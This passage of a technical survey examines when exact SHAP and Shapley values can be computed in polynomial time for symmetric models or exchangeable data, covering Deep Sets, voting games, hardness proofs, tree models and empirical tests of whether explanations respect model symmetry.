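where ψ turns each element into a list of numbers, and ρ turns the sum of these lists into an output. The survey *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025) explains why the design is so general: for a fixed number of inputs, models of this form can approximate any continuous symmetric function as closely as we like.

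The threshold model is a Deep Sets model in which ψ leaves each number unchanged and ρ compares the total with q. Real networks usually avoid such jumps, but making ρ continuous doesn't remove the hardness. One example is ρ(s) = max(0, s − w), a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which is one of the most common building blocks of neural networks. With reference 0, this gives the bankruptcy game, which models creditors dividing what is left of a bankrupt firm. *On Computing the Shapley Value in Bankruptcy Games* (Yamazaki and Matsui, 2025) cites a proof by Aziz that computing its Shapley value is #P-complete.

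We can also derive the hardness from the voting game. For a whole-number total s,

max(0, s − q + 1) − max(0, s − q)

is 1 if s is at least q and 0 otherwise. By linearity, the voting game's Shapley values are therefore the differences between the SHAP values of two one-ReLU models. A polynomial-time method for Deep Sets models with a one-number encoding and a single ReLU would solve every weighted voting game.

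A tiny change in a ReLU's threshold w can change how hard its SHAP values are to compute. Yamazaki and Matsui prove that if w is exactly half the total of the values in x, each feature's SHAP value is half the feature's own value. This holds because a feature's contributions in any ordering and in the reverse ordering add up to its full value. For x = (4, 3, 2, 1) and w = 5, the SHAP values are 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5. Now suppose one feature has the value 1, all the others are even, and w is half a unit above half the total. The SHAP value of the feature with value 1 is less than 1/2 if some subset of the other features adds up to exactly half of their total, and 1/2 otherwise. Deciding whether such a subset exists is NP-complete.

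Exact SHAP values are still tractable for some Deep Sets models. If ρ is linear, each element's SHAP value depends only on its own encoding and the reference. If ρ is a polynomial of low degree, we can again split each term's value equally among the elements involved. The table of sizes and sums works for any ρ if ψ produces a single small whole number.

If each element is encoded as more than one number, the table needs a separate dimension for each number. Suppose there are 100 elements and every number is a whole number from 0 to 9. The table needs about 91,000 entries with one number per element, 82 million with two, and 74 billion with three. With ten, it would have more entries than there are coalitions. Neural networks often use dozens or hundreds of numbers per element, and the numbers aren't whole, so the table rarely helps with a trained network.

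Researchers already compute attributions for such models. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) uses a Deep Sets network to score sets of retrieved sentences and bases each sentence's importance on its Shapley value. Leaving out a sentence removes its term from the sum, just as replacing it with a reference element that ψ encodes as zero would, so the hardness result also applies to this kind of game. The result is worst-case, so Shapley values could be easier to compute for a particular trained network.

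Approximation can be much easier than exact computation. For the one-ReLU game, Yamazaki and Matsui show that averaging contributions over random orderings gives any desired relative accuracy in polynomial time. By their bounds, about 415 million orderings are enough to estimate all 100 shares to within 1 percent with 95 percent probability, or about 166,000 if w is at most half the total.

Another option is to change the attribution rule. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) trains a Deep Sets network with a nonlinear final stage, notes that it has no closed-form attribution, and integrates its gradient along a path instead. If the model applies a smooth ρ to a plain sum and the path is a straight line from zero to x, this rule divides ρ(P_1) − ρ(0) in proportion to the feature values. This takes almost no computation but does not give the Shapley value. For a slightly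 smoothed version of the threshold model at (4, 3, 2, 1), the shares would be close to 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The 3 and the 2 would get different credit, even though replacing one with the other in a coalition never changes whether it reaches the threshold.

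## Is symmetry of the model alone, or of the data alone, enough?

Symmetry of the model or of the data alone is enough in some cases, at least when every feature is either 0 or 1. With a symmetric model, we can compute SHAP values in polynomial time if the features are independent, even if each has a different probability of being 1, but computing conditional SHAP values can become #P-hard if the features depend on each other. With symmetric data, we can compute SHAP values in polynomial time for linear models and sums of decision trees, but doing so for logistic regression is #P-hard.

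### From average outputs to SHAP values

Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that, for independent features, computing a model's SHAP values is as hard as computing its average output, up to a polynomial factor. One half of the proof follows directly from the efficiency property. The SHAP values add up to f(x) − v(∅), so subtracting their sum from f(x) gives the average output v(∅).

The other half turns average outputs into SHAP values. Let V_k be the total of v(S) over all coalitions of size k. For each feature, toss a coin that comes up heads with probability t. On heads, the feature takes its value from x, and on tails we draw its value from the data distribution. Any particular coalition of size k has probability t^k (1 − t)^(n−k) of being the set of heads, so the model's average output is

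E_t = Σ_k t^k (1 − t)^(n−k) × V_k.

The features are still independent after the coin tosses, and only their probabilities have changed. If x_j = 1 and feature j was 1 with probability p_j, it is now 1 with probability t + (1 − t)p_j. A method for computing average outputs therefore gives us E_t for any t. Using n + 1 different values of t gives n + 1 linear equations for the totals V_0, …, V_n, and these equations always have exactly one solution.

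To find feature i's share, we apply this to the other features twice, once with feature i fixed at its value in x and once with it drawn at random. Dividing the total for each coalition size by the number of coalitions of that size gives the averages in the coalition-size form of the Shapley value. Barceló, Cominetti and Morgado show in *When is the Computation of a Feature Attribution Method Tractable?* (2025) that 2n average outputs per feature are enough.

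The original proof starts with yes/no features and then extends the result to features with more values. *Errata for "On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations"* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2024) corrects an error in the extension, where the probabilities in a constructed distribution did not add up to 1. The theorem still holds, and the proof by Barceló and colleagues handles any finite number of values directly.

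The average output of many models is easy to compute. For a linear model, it is the output at the average input. For a decision tree, it is a sum over the leaves, and the chance of reaching a leaf is a product with one factor for each feature tested on the way. For a random forest that predicts a number, it is the average of the trees' average outputs. When the features are independent, SHAP values for all these models can be computed in polynomial time, even if neither the model nor the data is symmetric.

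### A different probability for every feature

The output of a symmetric model depends only on the number of ones, so to find its average we need only the distribution of that number. Let q(c) be the probability that c of the features considered so far are 1. Bringing in another feature, which is 1 with probability p, gives

new q(c) = (1 − p) × old q(c) + p × old q(c − 1).

The model's average output is Σ_c q(c) × g(c), where q(c) is the probability that exactly c of the n features are one, and g(c) is the model's output for c ones. Computing q by adding one feature at a time, and then taking the sum, takes O(n²) steps. By the theorem of Van den Broeck and colleagues, SHAP therefore takes polynomial time for every symmetric model with independent yes/no features.

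Suppose a model outputs the majority of three features, which are 1 with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the input is (1, 1, 1). If we know none of the features, the probability of a majority of ones is 0.5. Knowing only feature 1 raises it to 0.9, only feature 2 to 0.84, and only feature 3 to 0.6. Knowing any two raises it to 1. No two features are symmetric players, even though the model is symmetric and the three values are equal, because the data condition fails for every pair.

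The totals V_0 to V_3 are 0.5, 2.34, 3 and 1. We can check the equation at t = 1/2, where the features are 1 with probabilities 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9. The average output is then 0.855, which equals (0.5 + 2.34 + 3 + 1)/8. Adding feature 1 to a coalition raises its value by an average of 0.4 at size 0, 0.28 at size 1 and 0 at size 2. The SHAP value of feature 1 is the mean of these three numbers, 0.68/3 ≈ 0.227. The other two features have smaller SHAP values, about 0.197 and 0.077, and were more likely to be 1.

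With 100 different probabilities there can be 100 types, and type counting would then go through all 2^100 coalitions. Averaging by coalition size avoids this, and we can do it without solving any equations. Let T(k, c) be the total, over all coalitions of size k, of the probability that the completed input has c ones. Bringing in feature j gives

new T(k, c) = old T(k − 1, c − x_j) + (1 − p_j) × old T(k, c) + p_j × old T(k, c − 1).

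In the first term, feature j joins the coalition and has its known value. In the other two, it stays outside and has a random value. Multiplying T(k, c) by g(c) and summing over c gives V_k. For 100 features, the table has about 10,000 entries, so computing one feature's share takes about a million updates and computing all the shares takes about 100 million.

The same method works for any fixed number of possible values, with a separate count for each value, but the table grows quickly. For 100 ratings from 1 to 5, it has more than 400 million entries. If the number of values isn't fixed, even computing the average output of a symmetric model can be #P-hard. For example, when each feature j is equally likely to be 0 or a_j, the average output of the threshold model is the fraction of subsets of the a_j that add up to at least q.

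Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, also average by coalition size, for a much larger class of yes/no models with independent features. These models are logical circuits in which the inputs of an AND gate never share a feature ("decomposable") and two inputs of an OR gate are never true at the same time ("deterministic"). Starting from the features, the algorithm computes each gate's average output for every coalition and adds up these averages over all coalitions of the same size. It gets an OR gate's totals by adding those of its inputs. For an AND gate, it multiplies the inputs' totals, because the inputs depend on separate, independent features, and sums over the ways to split the coalition's size between them.

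One of their examples is a circuit that accepts a conference paper if it follows the guidelines and has either a deep theoretical result or, failing that, both a new framework and nice applications. The features are independent fair coin flips. For a paper that has everything except the deep result, the SHAP values are 23/64 for the guidelines, −9/64 for the missing result, and 15/64 each for the framework and the applications. The last two features are symmetric players, but the algorithm doesn't use this symmetry.

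Every symmetric yes/no model has a small circuit of this kind. The circuit goes through the features in order and counts the ones, which takes about n²/2 branching points. These models therefore fall under the theorem of Arenas and colleagues, who also show that SHAP can be #P-hard if either of the two properties is missing.

Baseline SHAP with an input of all ones and a reference of all zeros doesn't require probabilities. *From Shapley Value to Model Counting and Back* (2023) reduces computing the Shapley values of a yes/no function to counting, for each k, the inputs with k ones for which the function outputs yes. A symmetric function gives the same output for all C(n, k) inputs with k ones, so each count is either C(n, k) or zero.

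### Symmetric models with a list of background records

Interventional SHAP takes polynomial time for a symmetric model with yes/no features and a list of background records, even if the features in those records depend on each other in arbitrary ways. We can derive this by applying type counting to one record at a time.

In the baseline game for a background record z, features with the same value in x and z are null players, so we can leave them out. Of the remaining features, a are 1 in x and 0 in z, and b are 0 in x and 1 in z. Any two features in the same group have equal values in x and equal values in z, so they are symmetric players. The game therefore has at most two types and (a + 1)(b + 1) profiles.

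With 100 features, the number of profiles is largest when a = b = 50, which gives 51 × 51 = 2,601. A background of 100 records therefore needs at most 260,100 profile values. The model has to run at most 101 times, once for each possible number of ones. By linearity, the interventional SHAP values are the averages of the baseline values over the records.

The averaged game can have far more types than any of the separate games. Take the majority of three at the input (1, 1, 1) again, with the background records (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). In the first two games, feature 1 is a null player and the other two features receive 1/2 each. In the third, feature 2 is the null player and features 1 and 3 receive 1/2 each. The averages are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, so no two features are symmetric players in the averaged game. Looking for types in that game would save nothing, but the problem is easy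 if we look for them in each record's game separately.

Marzouk and colleagues prove more generally that interventional SHAP takes polynomial time for weighted automata, which read the features in order and update a list of numbers at each step. This implies the same result because an automaton with n + 1 states can count ones.

With naive Bayes data, fixing the feature that influences all the others makes the rest independent. The interventional value of a coalition is then a weighted average of its values in two games with independent features, so the SHAP values are weighted averages too. For a symmetric model, computing them also takes polynomial time.

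### Where a symmetric model is not enough

Computing conditional SHAP values from a list of records is #P-hard, even for a model that just returns one of the features. Computing the model's average output takes a single pass over the list, so when features are dependent, an efficient way to compute average outputs no longer guarantees an efficient way to compute SHAP values.

A small list shows where the difficulty comes from. The input is all ones, and the model returns feature 0.

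| Record | Feature 0 | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For a coalition S without feature 0, the value v(S) is 1 divided by the number of records that match S, meaning they have a 1 for every feature in S. It is 1/3 for {3}, 1/2 for {1}, and 1 for {1, 2}. A is the only matching record exactly when S contains a feature where B has a 0 and a feature where C has a 0. Each record other than A therefore corresponds to a clause of a logical formula, and the coalitions that only A matches are the formula's solutions.

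To prove the hardness result, Van den Broeck and colleagues compute SHAP values for many versions of a list with added rows and columns, then set up equations from these values. Solving the equations gives the number of coalitions of each size that match each number of records. These counts include the number of solutions of the formula, which is #P-hard to compute.

Conditional SHAP on a list of records is also #P-hard for symmetric models, as we can see from the same lists. Record A has four ones and the others have at most three, so a model that outputs 1 for four or more ones gives the same output on every record as the model that outputs the value of feature 0. Conditional SHAP uses only the outputs on the records, so the two models have the same SHAP values. A threshold on the number of ones works for every list in the proof, because the record with a 1 for feature 0 always has more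 ones than any other record.

We can adapt their naive Bayes theorem similarly. In its proof, feature 0 influences n other features, and the model returns feature 0. Learning that feature i is 1 multiplies the odds that feature 0 is 1 by e^(m k_i), where k_i is a whole number and m is large. A coalition's value is then close to 1 if its k_i add up to more than half of the total, and close to 0 otherwise. If we could compute the SHAP value of feature 0 accurately, we could determine whether the numbers k_i split into two groups with equal sums, which is an NP-complete problem.

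We can make the model symmetric by adding n exact copies of feature 0 to the data. The input then has at least n + 1 ones if feature 0 is 1 and at most n if it is 0, so a threshold of n + 1 ones returns feature 0 for every possible record. A coalition that contains a copy has the value 1, and the other coalitions keep their old values. If we shift the prior odds of feature 0 so that the cut-off moves by one unit, the SHAP value of feature 0 changes noticeably exactly when some of the k_i add up to the number between the old and new cut-offs. Conditional SHAP is therefore NP-hard for this symmetric model as well.

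### Symmetric data with an asymmetric model

Logistic regression computes a weighted sum s of the features and converts it into the probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that its SHAP values are #P-hard to compute even if the features are independent fair coin flips. Such features are exchangeable, so symmetry of the data alone is not enough.

The proof again uses equal splits. Take n whole numbers with the total 2c, and let feature i decide whether the i-th number is in or out. With large weights proportional to the numbers and a suitable constant term, the model's output is almost 1 if the chosen numbers add up to more than c, and almost 0 otherwise. Now pair each choice with its opposite. If both add up to exactly c, both outputs are almost 0. Otherwise exactly one of them is almost 1. If P of the 2^n choices add up to exactly c, the average output is therefore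 very close to

(2^n − P)/2^(n+1).

For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the choices {3} and {1, 2} add up to 3, so P = 2 and the formula gives 6/16 = 3/8. This is correct because three of the eight choices add up to more than 3. By efficiency, we can compute the average output from the SHAP values, and from the average output we can compute P, which is #P-hard.

The result extends to neural networks with sigmoid activation functions, since a single sigmoid neuron is a logistic regression, and to naive Bayes classifiers, which are equivalent to logistic regressions. Baseline SHAP is no easier, because with an input of all ones and a reference of all zeros, a logistic regression with large enough weights approximates a weighted voting game as closely as we like. Rounding its SHAP values then gives the voters' exact Shapley values.

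These models lack symmetry in their weights. If a logistic regression has only w distinct weights and the features are exchangeable, two features with the same weight and the same value are symmetric players. There are therefore at most 2w types of player, so computing SHAP values takes polynomial time for any fixed w.

Arenas and colleagues prove a stronger limit for models that consist of a list of alternatives, such as "approve if the applicant has a salary and a guarantor, or a house and a guarantor, or a salary and savings". Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time randomized method can approximate these models' SHAP values to any desired relative accuracy, even when the data are fair coin flips and each alternative has at most two requirements. If the alternatives can be longer, there isn't even an efficient way to tell which of two features has the larger SHAP value. Random sampling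 still gives a small absolute error, so the hard cases are SHAP values close to zero and features whose values are nearly equal.

### Linear models and decision trees

With exchangeable yes/no features, conditional SHAP takes polynomial time for some asymmetric models. The following argument is derived from the definitions and is not a published theorem. It splits the model into simple pieces, each of which treats most features alike.

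If the model returns the value of feature 1, the other features still matter in conditional SHAP because they carry information about feature 1. When the features are exchangeable, only the numbers of known 1s and known 0s among these other features matter. The players therefore form at most three types: feature 1, the other features that are 1 in x, and the other features that are 0 in x.

For example, suppose three draws from a Pólya urn, in which drawing a colour makes it more likely to be drawn again, give the input (1, 1, 0). When feature 1 is not in the coalition, the probability that it is 1 is 1/2 if we know neither of the other features, 2/3 if we know only feature 2, 1/3 if we know only feature 3, and 1/2 if we know both. The SHAP values of features 1, 2 and 3 are 1/2, 1/12 and −1/12.

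A linear model is a weighted sum of such models, so by linearity we can compute the SHAP values for each one separately and take the same weighted sum, even if the weights are all different. With 100 features, each of the 100 games has at most 2 × 50 × 51 = 5,100 profiles, so there are at most about half a million in total.

*Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) similarly writes a decision tree as a sum with one term per leaf, equal to the leaf's value if the input reaches that leaf and 0 otherwise. With yes/no features, a leaf requires some features to be 1 and some to be 0, and it doesn't test the rest. Two features with the same requirement and the same value in x are symmetric players in the leaf's game, because exchanging them doesn't change the leaf's term, the data distribution or the input. There are three possible requirements (1, 0 or none) and two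 possible values, so each leaf's game has at most six types of feature.

In fact there are at most five. If a feature contradicts the leaf, by being 0 where the leaf requires 1 or the reverse, any coalition that includes it has value 0. All contradicting features are therefore symmetric to one another.

The value of every other coalition comes from a small table. Let r(a, b) be the probability that a particular set of a features are all 1 and a particular set of b others are all 0. Considering one more feature gives r(a, b) = r(a + 1, b) + r(a, b + 1), so we can fill in the whole table in O(n²) steps, starting from the probabilities of complete inputs. Suppose a coalition contains s ones and u zeros, and the leaf still requires α unknown features to be 1 and β unknown features to be 0. Its value is then

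(leaf value) × r(s + α, u + β)/r(s, u).

With 100 features and five types, a leaf has at most 21^5, or about 4.1 million, profiles. Most trees are shallow, so their leaves have far fewer. If a leaf tests six features, it has at most 27 × 48 × 48 = 62,208 profiles, so 100 trees with 64 such leaves each need at most about 400 million values. Each value is a ratio of two table entries, so a computer can compute them all quickly.

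The argument works only if the model adds up its trees' outputs. If the trees vote and the model returns the winning class, linearity no longer applies, and Marzouk and colleagues prove that computing SHAP values is then hard even when the features are independent.

Van den Broeck and colleagues show that an early version of TreeSHAP, from 2018, can get these conditional averages wrong. Their example has six records of two yes/no features, where (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur twice each, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) once each. The tree tests feature 1 first. If we know that feature 2 is 0, three records match, and feature 1 is 0 in two of them, so the branch for 0 should get weight 2/3. The algorithm instead gives both branches the weight 1/2, the overall frequency of each value of feature 1. Because these six records are exchangeable, the table gives the correct weight, r(0, 2)/r(0, 1) = (1/3)/(1/2) =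 2/3. For records in general, the #P-hardness theorem means that we can't expect to make the algorithm always exact and keep it polynomial-time.

The model that returns one feature treats the remaining features alike by ignoring them, so only the data can make its conditional SHAP values hard to compute. In the naive Bayes proof, each remaining feature depends on feature 0 with its own strength, and in the list of records each has its own pattern of ones and zeros. If all the strengths were equal, swapping two of the remaining features would leave the naive Bayes distribution unchanged, and the game would again have at most three types.

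### Symmetric probability spaces

Van den Broeck and colleagues left symmetric probability spaces for future work, citing research on symmetric weighted first-order model counting. This research deals with distributions over facts about a group of individuals. A logical sentence, such as "friends of smokers smoke", describes which combinations of facts are possible. Each fact's weight depends on the kind of fact but not on the individuals involved, so renaming the individuals leaves the distribution unchanged.

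For some first-order logic sentences, we can compute the total weight of all possible combinations of facts in time polynomial in the number of individuals. *Lifted Algorithms for Symmetric Weighted First-Order Model Sampling* (2023) proves that the computation stays polynomial for these sentences after we fix any set of facts about single individuals, such as who smokes. Computing the value of one coalition in conditional SHAP requires this kind of total. Exchangeable yes/no features are the simplest case, with one fact per individual.

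Suppose instead that each feature records whether two people are friends. Twenty people have 190 possible friendships, which gives 2^190 ≈ 1.6 × 10^57 coalitions. There are only 20! ≈ 2.4 × 10^18 ways to rename the people, and a group of equivalent coalitions can't be larger than that, so at least 6 × 10^38 groups remain. Grouping coalitions by symmetry therefore can't make this case tractable, although averaging by coalition size might still work for particular models.

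There seems to be no published follow-up on SHAP for these spaces. The closest work is by Marzouk and colleagues, who study SHAP on data from hidden Markov models. In these models, a hidden state changes from one feature to the next and determines the probabilities of each feature's values. They prove that baseline and interventional SHAP take polynomial time on such data for linear regression and sums of trees, and that conditional SHAP is #P-hard. A small hidden Markov model can represent exchangeable yes/no data, with a state that records the number of ones so far and the latest value. The leaf-by-leaf calculation therefore solves a tractable special case of a problem that is hard in general.

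### Combinations of model and data

The table covers yes/no features. "Sum of trees" means an ensemble that adds or averages its trees' outputs. "Hard" means that some models and data of the given kind are hard, but not necessarily all.

| Data and version of SHAP | Symmetric model | Linear model or sum of trees | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reference input, baseline | Polynomial | Polynomial | #P-hard |
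| Exchangeable, interventional or conditional | Polynomial | Polynomial | #P-hard |
| Independent with unequal probabilities, interventional or conditional | Polynomial | Polynomial | #P-hard |
| Naive Bayes, interventional | Polynomial | Polynomial | #P-hard |
| Naive Bayes, conditional | NP-hard | NP-hard | #P-hard |
| List of records, interventional | Polynomial | Polynomial | #P-hard |
| List of records, conditional | #P-hard | #P-hard | #P-hard |

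## Which real models and datasets have interchangeable features, and how can one check?

Few real problems meet all the requirements. Neural networks for point clouds and other sets treat their inputs alike, but the elements of a set usually all differ, so few of them are symmetric players. Yes/no answers and small counts repeat many times within one input, but most models give each a different weight. The best candidates are scores designed as unweighted counts.

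| Players | Symmetric model? | Exchangeable data? | Few values? | What symmetry saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columns of an ordinary table | No | No | Some columns | Little |
| Questionnaire items, scored by their sum | Yes | Rarely | Yes | A lot, if there are many items |
| Votes in an ensemble | Yes, if votes count equally | Rarely | Yes | A lot |
| Allele counts in an unweighted burden score | Yes | No | Yes | Some, after removing null players |
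| Presence of each vocabulary word | No | No | Yes | Little |
| Word positions in a bag-of-words model | Yes | Only if shuffled | No | Only for repeated words |
| Points in a point cloud | Yes | If stored in random order | No | Only reuse for reordered inputs |
| Retrieved sentences | Yes, in some models | Not needed if absence is the reference | No | Only reuse for reordered inputs |
| Atoms in a molecule | Only if their bonds move too | Not needed with a common reference | Yes | Some, for atoms with the same neighbours |
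| Text tokens with position information | No | No | No | Nothing |

The conclusions about questionnaires, votes, allele counts and tokens with positions are based on how such models work, not on a survey of models in use.

### Tables, scores and votes

Age and income are not interchangeable, because no sensible model treats a person the same when an age of 40 and an income of 52,000 are swapped. Crabbé and van der Schaar leave tabular data out of their study of model symmetries because it lacks the structure that their definitions need. A table can still contain a block of interchangeable columns, such as twelve that record whether a customer paid late in each month. These columns are interchangeable if the model uses only their total, but not if it gives recent months more weight.

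A questionnaire scored by its sum is a better case. Suppose it has nine items rated from 0 to 3 and flags anyone with a total of at least 10. Somebody rates three items 3, three items 2 and three items 0. With a reference of all zeros, the three items rated 0 are null players and the other six form two types of three, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 profiles. Each item rated 3 has a SHAP value of 13/60, and each item rated 2 has 7/60. The SHAP values therefore differ by a ratio of almost 2 to 1, although the ratings differ by 3 to 2. Nine items have just 512 coalitions, so type counting is unnecessary here, but it becomes useful for questionnaires with 30 items or more.

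With a random background, the data condition usually fails because people agree with some items more often than with others. As with yes/no features, we can still use type counting on one background record at a time. If each item has k possible values, removing the null players leaves at most k(k − 1) types per record, or 12 for ratings from 0 to 3.

A genetic burden score counts the rare variants a person carries in a gene, with 0, 1 or 2 copies of each. The variants differ in frequency, so the data are not exchangeable, and if the score weights variants by rarity or likely harm, the model isn't symmetric either. An unweighted count is symmetric, and if the predicted risk is a nonlinear function of it, the SHAP values are not trivial. Suppose there are 200 variants, the patient has one copy of three of them, and a person in the background data has one copy of two others. The two people match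 on the other 195 variants, which are therefore null players in the game for this background record. The five variants that differ have 4 × 3 = 12 profiles, compared with 32 coalitions without symmetry, so almost all of the reduction comes from the null players.

In an ensemble that takes a majority vote, we can treat the votes as the features. If 70 of 101 classifiers vote yes and the reference is a no from every classifier, each yes vote has a SHAP value of 1/70 and each no vote has a value of 0. These values are exact and take almost no computation, but they don't show how the prediction depends on inputs such as age or income. Symmetry among the votes doesn't make those inputs interchangeable. Ensembles that weight their members by accuracy are weighted voting games, for which exact Shapley values are hard to compute in general.

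### Words, points, sentences and atoms

Whether a text model is symmetric can depend on what we choose as the players. A bag-of-words model counts how often each word occurs and ignores word order, so it is symmetric if the players are positions in the text, although each position can hold any word in the vocabulary. The same model is not symmetric if the players are vocabulary words, each present or absent, because "wonderful" and "dreadful" affect a film review's predicted rating differently.

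Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a model of the second kind on film reviews of up to 128 tokens, with a vocabulary of 1,000. If every position has the same reference, two positions are symmetric players when they hold the same word. Suppose a review of 128 words has 80 distinct ones. Even in the best case, where a single word accounts for all the repeats, there are 50 × 2^79 profiles, or about 3 × 10^25. That is about ten trillion times fewer than the 2^128 coalitions, but still far too many to evaluate.

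They also list transformers, the networks behind most language models, among the architectures with permutation symmetry. A transformer has this symmetry only if it receives no information about word order. If a model can distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog", exchanging two words can change its output, so the model condition fails.

Point-cloud models are symmetric in their input points, but the points have no repeated values. Every point on a scanned chair has its own coordinates, so a cloud of 1,000 points can have 1,000 types. In *Interpreting Representation Quality of DNNs for 3D Point Cloud Processing*, Shen, Ren and colleagues (2021) made Shapley values feasible by using 32 regions as the players instead of individual points. They selected 32 well-separated points from each cloud of 1,024 and assigned every other point to the nearest of these. To take a region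 out of a coalition, they moved its points to the centre of the cloud rather than deleting them, because some of the networks require a minimum number of points, in two cases more than 512.

Moving all missing points to the same place gives them a common reference, so the data condition holds. But the regions differ in shape and position, so they are not interchangeable. With 32 players there are 4.3 billion coalitions, and evaluating them all at a millisecond each would take 50 days per cloud, so Shen and colleagues estimated the Shapley values by sampling. Using regions rather than points as players reduced the computation but produced no attributions for individual points.

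*Shapley Context Pruning* is a current example that uses text. It scores sets of retrieved sentences with a Deep Sets network, which has 3 million parameters and encodes each sentence, together with the question, as 512 numbers. Two identical sentences would be symmetric players, but distinct sentences generally have distinct encodings, in which case symmetry does not reduce the computation.

Each question in the paper's multi-step reasoning datasets comes with about ten sentences, and the method samples 50 random orderings of them. That takes about 500 evaluations of the network, compared with 1,024 for exact values. For ten sentences, the paper's error bound guarantees only that the sampling error is below 49 percent of the value function's full range with 95 percent probability. Actual errors may be much smaller, but exact enumeration would eliminate sampling error with only about twice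 as many evaluations. That doubling matters during training, which computes Shapley values repeatedly. For a document with hundreds of sentences, enumeration is impossible and the network's symmetry doesn't help.

A graph neural network for molecules gives the same output if we renumber the atoms and their bonds consistently. If the atoms are the players, the bonds stay fixed, and all missing atoms get the same reference value, then two atoms are symmetric players when they are the same element and have the same neighbours, apart from each other. In ethane, two bonded carbons carry three hydrogens each. The hydrogens on one carbon are interchangeable with each other but not, in general, with those on the other carbon, so there are 4 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 64 profiles instead of 256 coalitions. The six carbons in a benzene ring occupy equivalent places, but they are not interchangeable in this sense,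 because exchanging two of them while the rest stay put changes which atoms are bonded.

### Do explanations respect the model's symmetry?

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested whether common explanation methods give consistent results when a symmetry of the model changes the input. They used seven datasets:

| Data | Model | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat recordings of 187 time steps | Convolutional network | Circular shifts in time |
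| Molecules, labelled as mutagenic or not | Graph neural network | Reordering the atoms |
| 3D objects of 1,000 points each | Deep Sets | Reordering the points |
| Film reviews | Bag-of-words network | Reordering the words |
| Pictures of clothing | Convolutional network | Shifts |
| Photographs (two datasets) | Residual network | Rotations and reflections |

The first five models are exactly symmetric by design, while the two for photographs are only approximately symmetric. For attribution methods, the test compares two lists of numbers, the explanation of the transformed input and the original explanation after the same transformation. The score is their average cosine similarity, which equals 1 if they always agree up to scale. Since 1,000 points have 1,000! orderings, the authors sampled 50 orderings per test example for both the point clouds and the molecules.

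Methods with an all-zero reference kept the symmetry, as the paper's theorems predict. Among methods with random references, Gradient Shap (a gradient-based approximation of SHAP) and Feature Permutation broke it. In five clothing pictures chosen to illustrate the failures, the similarity for Gradient Shap was between 0.06 and 0.21, although the shift did not change the model's predictions.

They also tested methods that don't attribute predictions to features. Some of these rank the training examples that influenced a prediction, and their output should not change when the input is reordered. This always held for methods based on the model's loss. Methods based on the model's internal representations, and methods that detect human concepts such as "has a foot", passed only if they used a layer that was unaffected by the symmetry. Averaging an explanation over several transformed inputs brought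 it closer to invariance, and averaging over all of them made it exactly invariant. For SHAP values, we would have to undo each reordering before averaging, or every feature would get the same value.

The most important result for type counting is that a model's explanations may not be nearly invariant even when its output is. During training, the photograph networks' predictions remained almost invariant, but their gradients lost most of the symmetry. The authors saw something similar in networks that had learned from shifted training examples to ignore shifts. Shifting an input hardly changed their predictions but did change the attributions.

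An explanation method can get a perfect score even when no features are interchangeable. For the film-review model, exact SHAP values with a common reference would score 1 even on a review that never repeats a word. The score can support reusing an explanation for a reordered input, but it can't be used to count types. Cosine similarity also ignores scale, so the score would stay the same if a method doubled every attribution after a reordering, although the efficiency property rules this out for SHAP.

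More recent work mostly concerns images. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) proves that rotating both the input and the reference image by a quarter-turn, or reflecting both, transforms its attributions in the same way. *DAVE* (2026) averages the attributions of vision transformers over small transformations, which suppresses the parts that don't move with the image. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) trains the model itself so that its attributions follow the transformation. None of the three papers addresses the number of symmetric players.

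### Reading symmetry off the model

The most reliable check is to look at how the model works. *Advances in Set Function Learning* describes three ways to make a model ignore the order of its inputs. Sorting the inputs before the model processes them, or combining the elements with a symmetric operation such as a sum or maximum, gives exact symmetry whatever the learned weights. Training on shuffled copies of the data gives only approximate symmetry, because no training set can include all n! orderings of a large input.

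We can check a neural network one layer at a time. Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, note that if a transformation doesn't affect the output of the early layers, it can't affect the output of the whole network. But a network can be symmetric even if its individual layers are not, so a layer-by-layer check can prove symmetry but can't rule it out. Kvinge and colleagues know of no systematic procedure for nonlinear functions in general.

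Some simple models are easy to check completely. In a logistic regression, two features are interchangeable exactly when their weights are equal. For a single decision tree with yes/no features, we can swap the labels of features i and j, then compare the new tree with the original. The two trees compute the same function unless the same input can reach a leaf in each tree with different outputs. For a tree with 64 leaves, this means checking 4,096 pairs of leaves. The method doesn't extend directly to a sum of 100 trees, where we would have to consider combinations of 100 leaves.

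Learned symmetry is harder to assess. Kvinge and colleagues measured how much image models' outputs changed under rotation and found that networks with random weights could be more invariant than networks trained or designed to be invariant. A model that barely responds to its input will pass any symmetry test. Kvinge and colleagues also found that invariance learned from transformed training images carried over only mildly to corrupted images. This matters for baseline and interventional SHAP, which run the model on mixtures of two inputs that may be unlike anything in the training data. A test on ordinary records can miss asymmetries that affect the coalition values, so we should test on the mixtures too.

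Even an exactly symmetric model can fail a test that requires identical outputs when features are swapped. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A test should allow for differences of that size.

### Visible and hidden types

Suppose a model outputs 1 if its inputs add up to at least 60 and 0 otherwise, the input is (30, 40, 50), and the reference is all zeros. Any two of the features reach 60 and none does so alone, so all three are symmetric players and each receives 1/3. The three conditions don't identify this symmetry because the three values differ.

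We can call types visible if they follow from the description of the model, the data and the input, and hidden if they appear only in the coalition values. In this example, the description suggests three types, but the game has only one. If we raise the threshold to 80, a coalition needs the 50 and at least one of the other two to reach it, so the game becomes the glove game, which has two types.

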